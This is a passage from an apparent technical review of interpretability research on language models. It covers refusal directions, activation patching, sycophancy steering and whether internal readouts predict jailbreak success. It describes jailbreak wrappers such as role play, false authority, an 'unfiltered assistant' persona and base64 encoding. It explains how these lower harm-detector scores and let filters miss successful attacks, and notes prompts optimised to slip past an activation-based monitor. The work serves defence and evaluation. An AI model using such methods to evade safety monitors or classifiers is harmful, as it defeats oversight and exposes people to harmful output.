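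Adding a direction for harmful requests to the questions about the model had the opposite kind of side effect. The model kept refusing, but words and phrases about danger and harm rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens in its replies, a change that counting only refusals would have missed. With random directions of equal size, the rate was 1.1–2.2 per 100 tokens.

### Where the number pattern is strongest

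In Cacioli's study, the best-organised layer had little specific effect. The models answered questions such as whether "three dozen" or "twenty-eight" is larger. Cacioli shifted the activations along a direction for numerical size and measured the average absolute change in the probability of an answer, using ten random directions as controls.

| Model and layer | Number direction | Random directions | Difference | Ratio |
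|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, layer 5 | 0.028 | 0.007 | 0.021 | 4.07 |
| Llama-3-8B, layer 23 | 0.011 | 0.009 | 0.002 | 1.22 |
| Mistral-7B, layer 13 | 0.011 | about 0.004 | about 0.007 | 2.85 |
| Mistral-7B, layer 22 | 0.001 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | 2.29 |

In Llama, the distances between number activations matched the ratios between the numbers best at layer 23 and only modestly at layer 5. Yet layer 5 had the more specific effect. (One of the paper's tables gives 0.001 instead of 0.011 for the effect at layer 23. The larger figure fits the reported ratio, and specificity is low with either.)

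A ratio can mislead when the effect is small. Mistral's ratio at layer 22 is 2.29, well above Llama's 1.22 at layer 23, but Mistral's effect there is a tenth of a percentage point.

Cacioli concludes that the models use the number direction in early layers but not in late ones, at least in this linear form. The contrast is suggestive, but even the effect at layer 5 was only 2.8 percentage points, in a model that was right 78.6% of the time. The analysis was also exploratory. The planned test used pairs of ordinary digits, which the models compared almost perfectly, leaving no room for an effect.

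The late direction may also have been a poor one, and a better one might have had a larger effect at layer 23. The regression that produced it had far more weights than data points, so many other directions would have fitted the data equally well. The regression also used sentences with digits, whereas the questions used expressions like "three dozen".

### Two nulls for one refusal direction

A null is the distribution of effects a researcher would expect if the target made no difference. Foo and Lee compared the same refusal effect with two nulls, and the effect looked far more specific against one than the other.

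One study of five models that add a speech component to an existing text model tested whether refusals of spoken requests depend on the speech component or the text model. The direction removed at each site was the average activation for harmful prompts minus the average for harmless ones. In Qwen2.5-Omni, removing it at layer 16 of the text model lowered the refusal margin by 7.10. Removing the corresponding direction where the speech component feeds into the text model lowered the margin by only 0.013. Setting the speech encoder's output to zero lowered it by 4.7, so the model was still using the audio.

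One null used random directions. The other used directions found by the same procedure, but separating two groups of harmless prompts, so they were unrelated to harm.

| Null | Change in margin (ignoring sign) | Difference from 7.10 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | At most 0.02 | At least 7.08 | At least 355 |
| Harmless against harmless, average of eight | 0.47 | 6.63 | 15 |
| Harmless against harmless, largest of eight | 1.89 | 5.21 | 3.8 |

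The differences are all large, while the ratio falls from over 350 to about 4. Random directions were a weak control because removing one takes away little of the activation. In a separate test, the researchers added the refusal direction to the activations of harmless prompts, which raised the margin by 7.24, whereas adding random directions lowered it by 0.24. This comparison is more convincing because the two additions can be exactly the same size.

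Foo and Lee judged the harmless-against-harmless test ambiguous under the decision rule they had set in advance. The effect of 7.10 is still well above the effects of all eight control directions, so not just any difference between two groups of prompts would produce an effect that large.

The effect at layer 16 may not be specific to harm. It dropped from 7.10 to 1.79 when the researchers replaced the templated prompts with natural ones from XSTest, a set of safe prompts that can sound dangerous. The new value is slightly below the largest harmless-against-harmless effect. The fairest test would repeat the harmless-against-harmless comparison with the XSTest prompts, but the effect specific to harmful content could be much smaller than 7.10.

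Foo and Lee attribute at least part of the drop to the form of the templated prompts. XSTest may also have made the contrast too strict. If its prompts sound dangerous enough to partly activate refusal, subtracting their average removes some of the refusal signal along with the confound. An off-target test with two other synthetic voices supports this explanation, since removing the direction lowered the margin by about 2.9 on XSTest's safe prompts and by 6.8–7.6 on its unsafe ones. The direction therefore also affects refusal-like responses to safe requests, and the researchers reasonably describe it as linked to refusal instead of harm.

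The effect on the margin also predicted changes in the replies poorly. Removing the direction turned 75% of Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals into harmful answers, while removing a random direction turned none. In two other models, the margin fell by similar amounts, but only 10% and 0% of refusals became harmful answers.

### Patches from the wrong source

A successful patch from a matching prompt suggests that the activation carried something the recipient needed. Tai (2026) tested this on school-level maths problems in *Selection-Aware Diagnostics for Chain-of-Thought Answer Hijacking*. Extra text before each problem, such as worked examples with wrong answers or a misleading puzzle, made a model fail problems it could otherwise solve. Tai then replaced the activation at one layer while the model generated its first token, and counted how many answers became correct.

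The standard patch used the activation from the same problem without the misleading text. The alternatives used the activation from one unrelated problem for every patch, random numbers with the same spread as normal activations, zeros, or the same problem's activation from a layer half as deep.

| Source of the patch | Llama-3-8B, wrong examples (30 problems) | Llama-3-8B, puzzle (60 problems) | Qwen2.5-7B, puzzle (31 problems) |
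|---|---|---|---|
| Same problem | 63% | 38% | 61% |
| One unrelated problem | – | – | 55% |
| Random numbers | 23% | 47% | 39% |
| Zeros | 37% | 33% | 16% |
| Same problem, shallower layer | 10% | 57% | – |

With wrong examples, patching in an activation from the same problem corrected 40 percentage points more of Llama's answers than patching in random numbers (95% interval 17 to 60), so the patch's content clearly mattered. With the puzzle, the same-problem patch corrected 8 points fewer than random numbers (interval −22 to +5), so there was no sign that the right source helped. In Qwen, an activation from an unrelated problem worked almost as well as one from the same problem.

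Patching in random numbers can correct the answer to a maths problem, even though they can't contain the solution, because the problem is still in the prompt. If the patch disrupts the influence of the misleading text, the model can solve the problem in its usual way. Tai calls layers where this happens fragile. High recovery at such a layer shows that a disturbance there matters, but it doesn't show that the layer holds the right answer or the method for finding it.

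Tai chose the layer where the same-problem patch worked best, which slightly favors that patch over patches from other sources. The same-problem patch still had no advantage in the puzzle experiment, and this bias makes that result more convincing. The bias probably inflates the 40-point gap a little, but not enough to explain it. The choice of layer was also unreliable. When Tai repeatedly split the problems in half, the layers that did well on one half usually did well on the other, but the best layer for Llama with wrong examples was never the same in both halves.

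An off-target test distinguishes the patch sources better. Tai applied the patches to 20 problems without misleading text, all of which Llama had answered correctly. Random numbers made 35% of these answers wrong and zeros made 55% wrong, while the activation from an unrelated problem made none wrong. The same-problem patch also made none wrong, but only because it replaces an activation with itself. Patching in random numbers therefore corrects some answers but breaks others, and an ordinary activation is a much less disruptive control.

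The puzzle result isn't settled. On the 20 problems in this test, the same-problem patch corrected 45% of the misled answers and random numbers corrected 25%, but with 60 problems random numbers corrected more. Even so, Tai shows that a patching effect needs to be compared with the effect of patching from the wrong source before it is interpreted as information restored from the right one.

### When the choice of tokens imitates a depth effect

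Specificity can also fail because of how researchers score the output. A common kind of study disturbs either the early or the late layers of a model and compares the damage on two collections of text. If disturbing the early layers hurts predictions on maths more than on encyclopedia articles, compared with the same gap for the late layers, it is tempting to conclude that early layers specialise in maths. The usual measure is a difference of differences:

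(early damage on maths − early damage on articles) − (late damage on maths − late damage on articles)

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade as Depth Specialization*, found a positive value in all five models they checked, which looks like a well-replicated effect. They then split the predictions of three of the models by the kind of token being predicted. They scored each model on the token three places ahead.

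| Model | All tokens | Spaces and other whitespace only | Whitespace excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.025 | 0.518 | −0.025 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.043 | 0.822 | −0.033 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.042 | 0.716 | −0.013 |

The positive effect came entirely from whitespace. In a solution that ends "The answer is 9", the space before the number is a separate token, so whitespace makes up 8–10% of the targets in the maths texts but less than 3% in the articles.

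The cause was how the models predicted whitespace, not how they reasoned about maths. When the researchers disturbed the late layers, the models predicted a single space at 70–91% of positions in the maths texts, whatever the right token was. This raised their accuracy on whitespace from about 2% to 79–95%. That gain counted as an improvement on maths, so the late layers looked less important for maths and the early ones more important by comparison.

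The overall result depends on how common whitespace is, even when the effect for each kind of token stays the same. In Qwen, if both collections have the average share of whitespace (5.3%), the other tokens contribute about −0.023 and the total is 0.053 × 0.518 − 0.023 = 0.004. With the articles' smaller share, the total falls to −0.012.

Li and colleagues also compared other pairs of text collections. Among the pairs they rated as medium or high risk from the tokens alone, all 14 positive results became negative without whitespace. The problem is unlikely to be this severe in most studies, because they rarely score a token three places ahead. With ordinary next-token prediction and a different disturbance, the whitespace effect was small. A small positive effect for content words remained, but it mostly reflected how many of those words the undisturbed model had predicted correctly, since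 a disturbance can only make a prediction wrong if it was previously right.

They recommend recording the target token for every prediction, reporting the effect for each kind of token, and recalculating the total with the same mix of tokens in both collections. If an effect remains, researchers should also check whether the undisturbed model was equally accurate on both collections.

Refusal margins carry a similar risk because they depend on which tokens researchers count as refusal. Foo and Lee included "I", since their models often start a refusal with "I'm sorry". They checked that none of 180 compliant answers from Qwen2.5-Omni began with "I", so the choice was safe for that model. In a model that starts helpful answers with "I'd be happy to", any layer that affects the use of "I" could look like a refusal layer.

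### One direction for two kinds of agreement

An intervention may affect two things even if the model represents them differently. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) looked for a direction in Llama-3-8B-Instruct that would make the model less sycophantic. The usual test checks whether the model agrees less often with the user's opinions. Buchan presented both sides of each topic, so a user might say that cats are better than dogs in one conversation and the reverse in another. A model that agrees with both is sycophantic. The topics also included facts, such as the shape of the Earth, on which the model should agree with only one side.

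Buchan took the average layer-8 activations before answers that disagreed with the user, subtracted the average before answers that agreed, and added the resulting direction while the model replied. Sycophantic agreement started at 93% and fell by 89%. Agreement with true statements started at 96% and fell by 14%, so the direction also made the model less likely to confirm, for instance, that the Earth is round. A test of only false statements would not have shown this, because the model almost never agreed with those even without the added direction.

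The off-target effect also depended on the prompt. When Buchan used a weaker push and asked the questions neutrally, agreement with true statements fell from 100% to 70%. When the prompt told the model to act like a friend in a casual conversation, agreement fell by only about 3%.

The two kinds of agreement were distinguishable in the activations. Buchan found the main directions of variation for each kind and measured their overlap on a scale where 1 means identical. The overlap was 0.15, compared with an average of 0.32 for random splits of the same activations. Yet the steering direction overlapped about equally with both sets of directions. Buchan concludes that a distinction can be readable from activations without being "writable" through them.

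This conclusion is too broad for the experiment. Buchan built the direction from the difference between agreeing and disagreeing, with sycophantic and factual agreement mixed together, so there was no reason to expect it to separate the two. A direction built from the difference between sycophantic and factual agreement might have done so.

The readable difference between the sycophantic and factual answers may come from their topics rather than from agreement. The sycophantic answers mostly concerned matters of taste, such as tea and coffee, while the factual ones concerned science and history. A random split wouldn't reveal a topic effect because the same topics would appear on both sides of the split.

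Since the direction overlapped equally with both kinds of agreement, Buchan suggests that the larger effect on sycophantic answers arises later, as the model generates its reply. The larger effect could also come from the outcome measure, because agreement rates as close as 93% and 96% can come from very different margins between "yes" and "no". A model that favors "yes" by a margin of 3 and one that favors it by 8 will both agree nearly every time, but a push of −5 would make the first usually disagree and barely change the second's answers. Measuring the margin would show whether the direction acts more strongly on sycophantic answers or whether those answers are just easier to change.

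## Predicting which jailbreaks succeed

Suppose a user wraps the lock-picking question in a cover story and claims to be a licensed security tester who needs full instructions. A researcher could use the model's activations to predict any of three things about this prompt:

- **Harmful intent.** Breaking into a neighbour's house is harmful whatever the cover story, so the plain question and the wrapped one have the same label.
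- **The presence of a wrapper**, which is text meant to get past a refusal. A harmless question can have one too, for example if the same security tester asks how to pick a ripe melon.
- **Success against a named model.** This label depends on what the model writes, so it also depends on the decoding rule and the judge.

Intent labels are the easiest to collect because nobody has to run the model to get them, so many researchers train and test detectors on harmful and harmless prompts. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) found that detectors that separate the two well give higher scores to attacks that are less likely to work.

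They also showed that a detector can easily mistake an encoding for harmful intent. When they encoded only the harmful prompts, using schemes such as base64, their harm score had an AUROC of 0.85–0.89. A simple statistic about the spread of characters reached at least 0.997 without a language model. When they encoded the harmless prompts as well, the harm score fell to chance (0.50–0.52), so it had been detecting the encoding.

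### The same requests, plain and wrapped

For the main experiment, Luo and colleagues took 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. They gave each request one of five kinds of wrapper: role play, a claim of authority, a simulated unfiltered assistant, a ready-made compliant opening or a research pretext. With the plain versions, this made 400 prompts. Each kind of wrapper covered 20 harmful and 20 harmless requests, so recognising a wrapper doesn't help to separate harmful from harmless prompts. Comparing the plain and wrapped versions of a request isolates the wrapper's effect.

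The researchers computed the harm score from the model's attention. Many attention-based detectors take readings at positions that depend on the prompt, so a wrapper can change the positions as well as the readings. To avoid this, the researchers inserted three trained vectors at a fixed place before the user's message and recorded how strongly the last token attended to them in 20 attention heads. A classifier turned these readings into a score between 0 and 1. It was trained on 2,000 prompts from another dataset, BeaverTails, and had an AUROC of 0.985 on held-out prompts from that dataset.

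Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct then answered the original prompts without the inserted vectors, always generating the most probable next token. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, labeled the replies.

| | Plain | Wrapped |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that led to harmful output | 5 of 100 | 27 of 100 |
| Intent AUROC (harmful against harmless requests) | 0.936 | 0.803 |
| Outcome AUROC (successes against failures, harmful requests only) | 0.128 | 0.220 |

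Wrapping made the harmful requests more than five times as likely to succeed, while the score became worse at recognising them as harmful. The change was concentrated in the harmful requests:

interaction = (wrapped harmful − plain harmful) − (wrapped harmless − plain harmless) = −0.257

Each term is an average score. Together with the average effect of wrapping (−0.094), this implies that a wrapper lowered the score of harmful requests by about 0.22 and raised the score of harmless ones by about 0.03.

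Among the wrapped attacks, 27 succeeded and 73 failed, and the score's AUROC for predicting success was 0.22 (95% interval 0.109 to 0.343). This means the successful attack had the higher score in only 22% of the 1,971 pairs of a successful and a failed attack. Reversing the score would give an AUROC of 0.78, but only among requests already known to be harmful. On ordinary traffic, the reversed score would rank harmless requests above harmful ones.

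### Why successful attacks have lower scores

Selection offers a fairly simple explanation. If Llama's refusals depend on internal signs of harm that overlap with the score, attacks with strong signs will tend to fail, leaving mostly attacks with weak signs among the successes. This would also explain the reversed ranking for plain requests, although that result rests on only five successes.

Luo and colleagues hypothesize that wrapping weakens the features the score relies on and separately changes the processes that govern compliance. Selection alone could produce the same ranking without a separate change, and their data can't distinguish the two explanations.

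The kind of wrapper accounts for part of the result. Two of the five kinds produced 21 of the 27 successes, so a kind that lowers the score and often succeeds would contribute to the reversal. Adjusting for the kind of wrapper raised the outcome AUROC to 0.333 (0.236 to 0.444), which is closer to chance but still reversed. A longer prompt also leaves less attention for any fixed position, but correcting for this didn't remove the reversal either.

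Four other internal readouts showed the same reversal as the inserted vectors, with outcome AUROCs between 0.145 and 0.248. One of them compares the scores of refusal words with those of agreement words at each layer, much like a refusal margin. Llama Guard's verdict on the prompt alone had an outcome AUROC of 0.507, so it predicted success almost no better than chance.

On average, attention heads in the first 11 layers were at chance for both intent and success. Heads in the middle and late layers had average AUROCs of 0.71–0.72 for intent and 0.26–0.27 for success. Picking the layers that best reveal harm would therefore also mean picking layers that rank successful attacks too low. The researchers caution that most of this contrast between intent and success would arise automatically if success depended only on the overall score, so it isn't good evidence that separate heads handle harm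 and compliance.

### Changing the model, the judge and the attack

The reversal was absent in Mistral-7B, which seldom refused. It produced harmful output for 68 of the plain requests and 70 of the wrapped ones, and a harm score computed from its own activations had an outcome AUROC of 0.470, close to chance. Qwen2.5-7B complied with only 10 wrapped requests, and its own score had an outcome AUROC of 0.078. This fits the selection explanation, because a model that rarely refuses filters out few of the requests with strong signs of harm. But the three models differ in many other ways, and the result for Qwen is based on 10 successes.

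The same wrapped request often succeeded against one model and failed against another. Llama and Mistral had different outcomes on 49 of the 100 requests. Some of this disagreement is due to chance, because a model's replies to the same prompt vary. With one reply per prompt, the three models disagreed on 64% of the requests, but this variation alone would produce about 54%. When Luo and colleagues sampled five replies per prompt and counted a success if any was harmful, the models disagreed on 81%, compared with 29% expected from chance. Success therefore depends on the model, but sampling one reply per prompt is a poor way to measure this.

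A second judge, Qwen3-14B, accepted only 14 of Llama Guard's 27 successes and found no others. The outcome AUROC was again 0.220. Further tests used seven stronger kinds of attack, including automated searches and long lists of examples. Of 23 comparisons across models, attacks and judges, 12 were reliably below chance and none was reliably above it. The pooled AUROC was 0.313 (0.212 to 0.422). Because the comparisons reuse many of the same requests, they amount to about 2.5 independent tests. No human checked the labels, and the automatic judges often disagreed.

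### A readout trained on success

As a positive control, Luo and colleagues trained a new classifier on the same internal features to predict jailbreak success. This tests whether the features lack information about success or a score trained on harm fails to capture it. They kept all versions of a request on the same side of the train-test split.

| Test | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| New requests with familiar wrappers | 0.930 | – |
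| A kind of wrapper left out of training | 0.875 | 0.800 to 0.939 |
| WildJailbreak, a collection with more varied wording | 0.725 | 0.680 to 0.788 |

With shuffled labels, the average was 0.497. The features therefore contained a good deal of information about success before Llama wrote anything.

A classifier could score well just by learning which wrappers tend to work, so the readout's AUROC of 0.930 should be compared with a baseline that uses only each wrapper's success rate. That baseline has an AUROC of about 0.77. The readout's higher score suggests that it also distinguished between requests with the same wrapper. Under the stricter judge, its AUROC fell to 0.883, and the researchers could no longer confirm that it beat the baseline.

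The researchers trained and tested a separate readout within the WildJailbreak collection, so this result doesn't show that a readout trained on the five wrappers transfers to new attacks. It is still a useful estimate of how well a readout can predict success for prompts that don't follow a few fixed templates. A classifier that used only the words in the prompt reached 0.651, so the internal readout added about 0.08 (0.016 to 0.139). Most of what the readout could predict about these prompts could therefore be predicted from their text alone.

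### What a filter would block

A filter needs a threshold as well as a ranking. Luo and colleagues set the threshold so that about 5% of harmless BeaverTails prompts would score above it. On a separate set of harmless BeaverTails prompts, the false-positive rate was 5.7%. They then applied the filter to the 100 wrapped harmful requests.

| | Successful attacks | Failed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 4 | 31 |
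| Admitted | 23 | 42 |
| Share blocked | 14.8% | 42.5% |

Before filtering, 27% of the harmful prompts succeeded. Of the 65 that the filter admitted, 23 (35%) succeeded. A harmful prompt that passes the filter is therefore more likely to succeed than an unfiltered one.

The filter reduces the number of successful attacks from 27 to 23, while blocking prompts at random with the same false-positive rate would stop only one or two. But most of the prompts it blocks are attacks that would have failed anyway. Raising the false-positive rate to 11.1% blocks 8 successful attacks and 59 failed ones. Of the 33 harmful prompts that remain, 19 (58%) succeed.

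The reversed ranking explains only part of this. Luo and colleagues estimate that at the 5% threshold, 53% of the successes that got through would have done so even without a wrapper. They attribute another 23% to wrappers lowering scores generally, and 24%, or about five attacks, to the reversed ranking. At the 10% threshold, the reversed ranking accounts for 53%.

If the researchers ranked the same harmful prompts with the readout trained on success and again admitted 65, about 4 of those would succeed instead of 23. This comparison includes only harmful prompts, so it doesn't show how many harmless ones the readout would block, which is the main drawback of running a filter.

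When harmful requests are rare, few of the filter's blocks prevent harmful output. If a service receives 10,000 prompts, of which 100 are wrapped harmful requests like those in the experiment, a false-positive rate of 5.7% means the filter blocks about 564 harmless prompts and 35 harmful ones. Only 4 of these 599 blocks, or about one in 150, prevent harmful output.

A threshold can also fail on new prompts even when the score still ranks them well. On WildJailbreak, the harm score separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.850, but a threshold chosen for a 1% false-positive rate on BeaverTails caught only 3% of the harmful prompts. A threshold chosen on WildJailbreak for the same false-positive rate would have caught 25%. The original threshold was too strict because harmless prompts scored lower on WildJailbreak than on BeaverTails, so an operator would need to recalibrate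 it on the service's own traffic.

### Transfer between families of attack

Luo and colleagues held out one wrapper at a time, but all five wrappers were short, readable templates. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2024) covers a much wider range, with 10,800 attempts and 35 kinds of attack, including invented scenarios, altered spelling, forced openings and long lists of examples. The researchers ran the attempts on five open models and used HarmBench's automatic judge to label which ones succeeded.

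Linear and nonlinear probes were trained on the activation at the prompt's last token to predict whether a jailbreak would succeed. When every kind of attack appeared in both the training and test sets, probes that used an average over all layers were more than 80% accurate on two Llama models and one Mistral model, and at least 70% accurate on a Qwen and a Gemma model. Probes on single layers became slightly more accurate with depth.

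The probes did much worse on unfamiliar attacks. Kirch and colleagues took the ten most successful kinds and left one out of training at a time. Accuracy on the missing kind was often below chance and usually averaged less than 70%. The exception was the Mistral model, which had little safety training and where the probes transferred consistently better. The researchers conclude that different attacks exploit different features of a prompt.

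This may be right, but the drop could have other causes. The split in the initial test was random, so the same harmful request could appear in both the training and test sets with different attacks around it. A probe could then do well partly by learning which requests a model tends to answer. Accuracy also depends on a threshold, and a new attack might shift all the scores enough to make the old threshold useless, even if successful jailbreaks still scored above failed ones. Reporting AUROC for each held-out attack would help distinguish a failure to rank jailbreaks correctly from a badly placed threshold.

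Luo and colleagues' score of 0.875 on a wrapper left out of training doesn't contradict this result, because they used a measure that ignores thresholds and their wrappers were much more alike. Their result supports transfer between similar cover stories, while the 35-attack study gives reason not to expect it between, say, a cover story and altered spelling.

The balanced datasets in the 35-attack study, where half the attempts succeeded, also make the probes look more useful than they would be in practice. The median attack succeeded in only 2–26% of attempts, depending on the model. For Llama-3.1-8B, the median was 4%. Suppose a probe correctly classifies 80% of successes and 80% of failures:

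| 1,000 attempts at a 4% success rate | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 40 successes | 32 | 8 |
| 960 failures | 192 | 768 |

Only 32 of the 224 flagged attempts, or 14%, would succeed. Predicting failure every time would be 96% accurate but would miss every successful attack. Anyone who reports a predictor of success should therefore state the success rate in the test set and the rate expected in use.

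### Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones

The choice of harmless prompts can matter as much as the choice of attacks. One feature of the entropy detector in *What Intermediate Layers Know* is the share of token-to-token steps in which entropy moves in the direction typical of harmful prompts. About two-thirds of the way through the network, this feature distinguished harmful prompts from ordinary harmless ones with an average AUROC of 0.941 on both Llama and Qwen3, and 0.759 on Gemma.

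The researchers then used JailbreakBench's harmless prompts, which resemble harmful requests in style. The average AUROCs fell to 0.348, 0.347 and 0.436. The paper attributes this to overlap between the two groups, but overlap alone would bring the AUROC close to 0.5. The AUROC against harmful prompts from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of forbidden requests, was 0.090 on Llama and 0.123 on Qwen3, so the feature still separated the two sets quite well, but in the wrong direction. It probably responds to how the prompts in each dataset are written, which happened to coincide with harm in the first test.

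The paper's harmful prompts came from benchmarks of harmful requests, although it describes the task as jailbreak detection. The researchers explicitly exclude jailbreak success from the study, and they had no labels to test whether the score could predict it. The Llama and Gemma models were also base models, without the chat training that teaches a model to refuse.

### Why a probe at the last token misses wrapped requests

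In a long prompt, the harmful request may come well before the last token. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) trained probes on last-token activations from plain harmful and harmless prompts. Doda then tested the probes on new harmful requests, with and without jailbreak templates, and on the safe but alarming prompts in XSTest.

| Share of prompts flagged | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo3-7B |
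|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| The same requests, wrapped | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| Safe XSTest prompts | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

Lowering the threshold would catch more wrapped requests, but the probes already flagged 23–36% of the safe prompts. Increasing the probes' internal width from 64 to 1,024 didn't reliably help. It raised detection of wrapped requests from 72.2% to 78.0% on Llama, but lowered it from 63.6% to 55.7% on OLMo3.

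The probes appear to have learned a contrast between harmful and harmless prompts that weakens when a harmful request is wrapped in a jailbreak. Doda compared the average activation of the missed jailbreaks with that of harmless prompts. Only 2.4–3.5% of the squared length of the difference lay in directions the probes could detect, compared with 9.0–12.6% for plain harmful prompts. At the last token, the missed jailbreaks differed from harmless prompts, but mostly in ways the probes could not detect.

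Doda next applied the same probes at earlier tokens. In 279 missed jailbreaks, software could locate the original request inside the wrapper, and the probe detected all 279 when applied at the request. This suggests that evidence of harm was present at the request but had become undetectable by the end of the prompt.

A high score at a token before the last one isn't strong evidence that a prompt is harmful. When Doda flagged any prompt with a high score at any token, the method caught every jailbreak but also flagged every safe XSTest prompt. The probe was trained only on last tokens, so its scores at other tokens may not mean the same thing. A better control would measure how often the probe also fires on the central request in a wrapped harmless prompt.

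Changes in activations over the course of a prompt proved more useful than any single high score. Doda fitted one statistical model to sequences of activations from harmful prompts and another to those from harmless prompts, then checked which model fitted a new prompt better. This method flagged 97.0–98.1% of wrapped requests and 6.0–15.0% of safe prompts. Doda offers it as a diagnostic tool, not a finished detector.

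The target here is still harmful intent, so the detection rates count every wrapped request equally, whether or not the attack would have worked. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, successful attacks tended to have low harm scores, so a last-token probe may miss a disproportionate share of them. Judging the models' replies to the missed prompts would test this.

### Predictors built from the Jacobian

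*Silent Alarm* proposes JADR (Jacobian Assessment of Danger Recognition), which uses the J-lens to measure how well a model recognises danger before it replies. For each prompt, JADR does the following:

1. Apply the J-lens to the last-token activation at every layer.
2. Take the 100 highest-ranked words at each layer.
3. Count how many appear on a fixed list of words about refusal, risk and illegality.
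4. Add up the counts over all layers.

The main score, SafetyAUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous prompt has a higher total than a randomly chosen safe one. The 313 dangerous prompts come from StrongREJECT. The safe prompts sound alarming but ask for something harmless, so it is harder for a model to score well by reacting to alarming words.

SafetyAUC describes a whole model rather than a single prompt. *Silent Alarm* uses it to compare six models at three levels of numerical precision, and checks the results against how often the models gave harmful replies. Even perfect agreement between the two measures would show only which models are safer. Predicting which attacks succeed would require comparing successful and failed attacks on the same model. The paper also acknowledges that a model with a high SafetyAUC may still produce a harmful reply.

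Mosafer (2026), in *From Latent Space to Jacobian Space*, adapted the protocol to four pairs of small models, each with a base version and a version trained to follow instructions. Mosafer also added a measure closer to gradient sensitivity:

amplification at layer ℓ = |U J_ℓ d| / median of |U J_ℓ v|

d is the average activation for harmful prompts minus the average for harmless ones, scaled to length 1, and v ranges over 64 random directions of the same length. J_ℓ is the averaged Jacobian, and U is the unembedding. A value of 2 means that a small step along d changes the output scores twice as much as a typical random step does.

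The highest amplification in each of the eight models was between 1.35 and 2.79. This is modest evidence of sensitivity to harm, because random directions are a weak control. A direction that separates two harmless topics might also have an amplification above 1. At the layer where amplification peaked in the largest instruction-trained model, Mosafer found that steering along d hardly changed SafetyAUC, and the small change was in the opposite direction to the one expected. Mosafer therefore treats amplification as a description of the model and not as evidence of cause.

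To study training more directly, Mosafer trained the base versions to prefer refusals, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to favour one reply over another.

| Model | SafetyAUC, developer's base version | SafetyAUC, developer's trained version | SafetyAUC before and after Mosafer's DPO | Refusal rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 0.697 | 0.581 | 0.668 → 0.758 | 64% |
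| SmolLM2-360M | 0.485 | 0.467 | 0.489 → 0.513 | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.665 | 0.564 | 0.728 → 0.541 | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.530 | 0.790 | 0.537 → 0.634 | 99% |

Mosafer emphasises the result for Qwen2.5-0.5B, whose refusal rate rose from 5% to 96% while its SafetyAUC fell almost to chance. If this holds up, a developer can't infer from a model's refusals that the J-lens will reveal danger in a prompt.

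However, this result comes from a single training run, and SafetyAUC rose in the other three models. Over-refusal is another possible explanation. Every training pair favoured a refusal, so the model may have learned to refuse safe prompts too. Words about refusal would then appear in the readout for both safe and unsafe prompts, and SafetyAUC would approach 0.5 even if the lens worked properly. The refusal rate on the safe XSTest prompts would help show whether this happened.

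The measurements are also unstable at this scale. Using random halves of the word list changed SafetyAUC by as much as 0.37, and only the difference between the two developer versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B kept the same sign in all 200 of these checks. A variant of DPO that penalised harm-related words in the J-lens readout produced nearly the same SafetyAUC as ordinary DPO, so this result provides little evidence that training can control the readout.

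Mosafer also found that prompts optimised against a simple J-lens monitor could get these models to start complying without triggering the monitor, although a separate judge rated few of the replies as harmful.

### A correlation from 30 pairs of prompts

Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, did compare a gradient-based measure with success on individual prompts. An attribution graph represents a model's computation as features connected by weighted links. The weight of a link from feature i to feature j is roughly:

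weight = (rate at which j's input changes with i) × (activation of i)

The researchers estimated the strength of a path by multiplying the weights along it. For each of 30 pairs of prompts, each with a harmless prompt and an attack, they found the 20 strongest paths for the harmless prompt and calculated how much the strength of those paths changed under the attack. They call the average relative change "path rerouting". On Llama-2-7B-chat, its correlation with jailbreak success was 0.461 (95% interval 0.189 to 0.722, p = 0.010).

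Only four of the 30 attacks succeeded, so relabeling one success could change the correlation considerably. The reported figures imply that rerouting averaged about 1.2 for the four successes and 0.6 for the other 26 attacks. Rerouting was one of four graph measures tested, and the other three did not correlate significantly with success. A simple correction for testing four measures raises the p-value to 0.04.

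The prompts weren't matched either. The harmless prompt might ask about photosynthesis while the attack told the model to ignore its training. Rerouting therefore includes the effects of changing the topic, intent and wrapper. Direct attempts to override the model's instructions never succeeded, while both successes the paper describes in detail moved gradually from a harmless topic to a harmful one. The correlation may partly reflect this difference between types of attack. Wagle and colleagues report that a threshold of 0.8 separated successes from failures among the gradual attacks, but a threshold picked from so few cases may not work on new ones.

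The interventions don't strengthen the case. For each successful attack, the researchers removed the three features that had increased most, but none of the four models' replies became a refusal. The paths might still matter, because they removed only individual features, not whole paths.

### A test of all three measurements

None of these studies tests a readout, a gradient and a patching effect together as predictors of jailbreak success.

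| Study | Measurement | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Attention readouts | Intent and success |
| Kirch and colleagues | Probes | Success |
| *What Intermediate Layers Know* | Entropy from the logit lens | Intent |
| Doda | Probes at one token or many | Intent |
| *Silent Alarm* | J-lens readout | Intent, compared between models |
| Mosafer | J-lens readout and averaged sensitivity | Mainly intent |
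| Wagle and colleagues | Gradient-based graphs | Success, with four positive cases |

Kirch and colleagues also used their probes to steer the models, which changed how often the models complied, but they didn't test whether the size of that effect on a prompt predicts whether the prompt succeeds.

A suitable test would start with several hundred harmful requests, each in a plain version and a version wrapped in a jailbreak. The researcher would sample several replies to each wrapped prompt and have at least two judges label them. For every prompt and layer, the researcher would then measure three things at the last token: a held-out probe score, the gradient of the refusal margin along the probe's direction (computed on that prompt alone), and the change in the margin when the plain version's activation replaces the wrapped version's.

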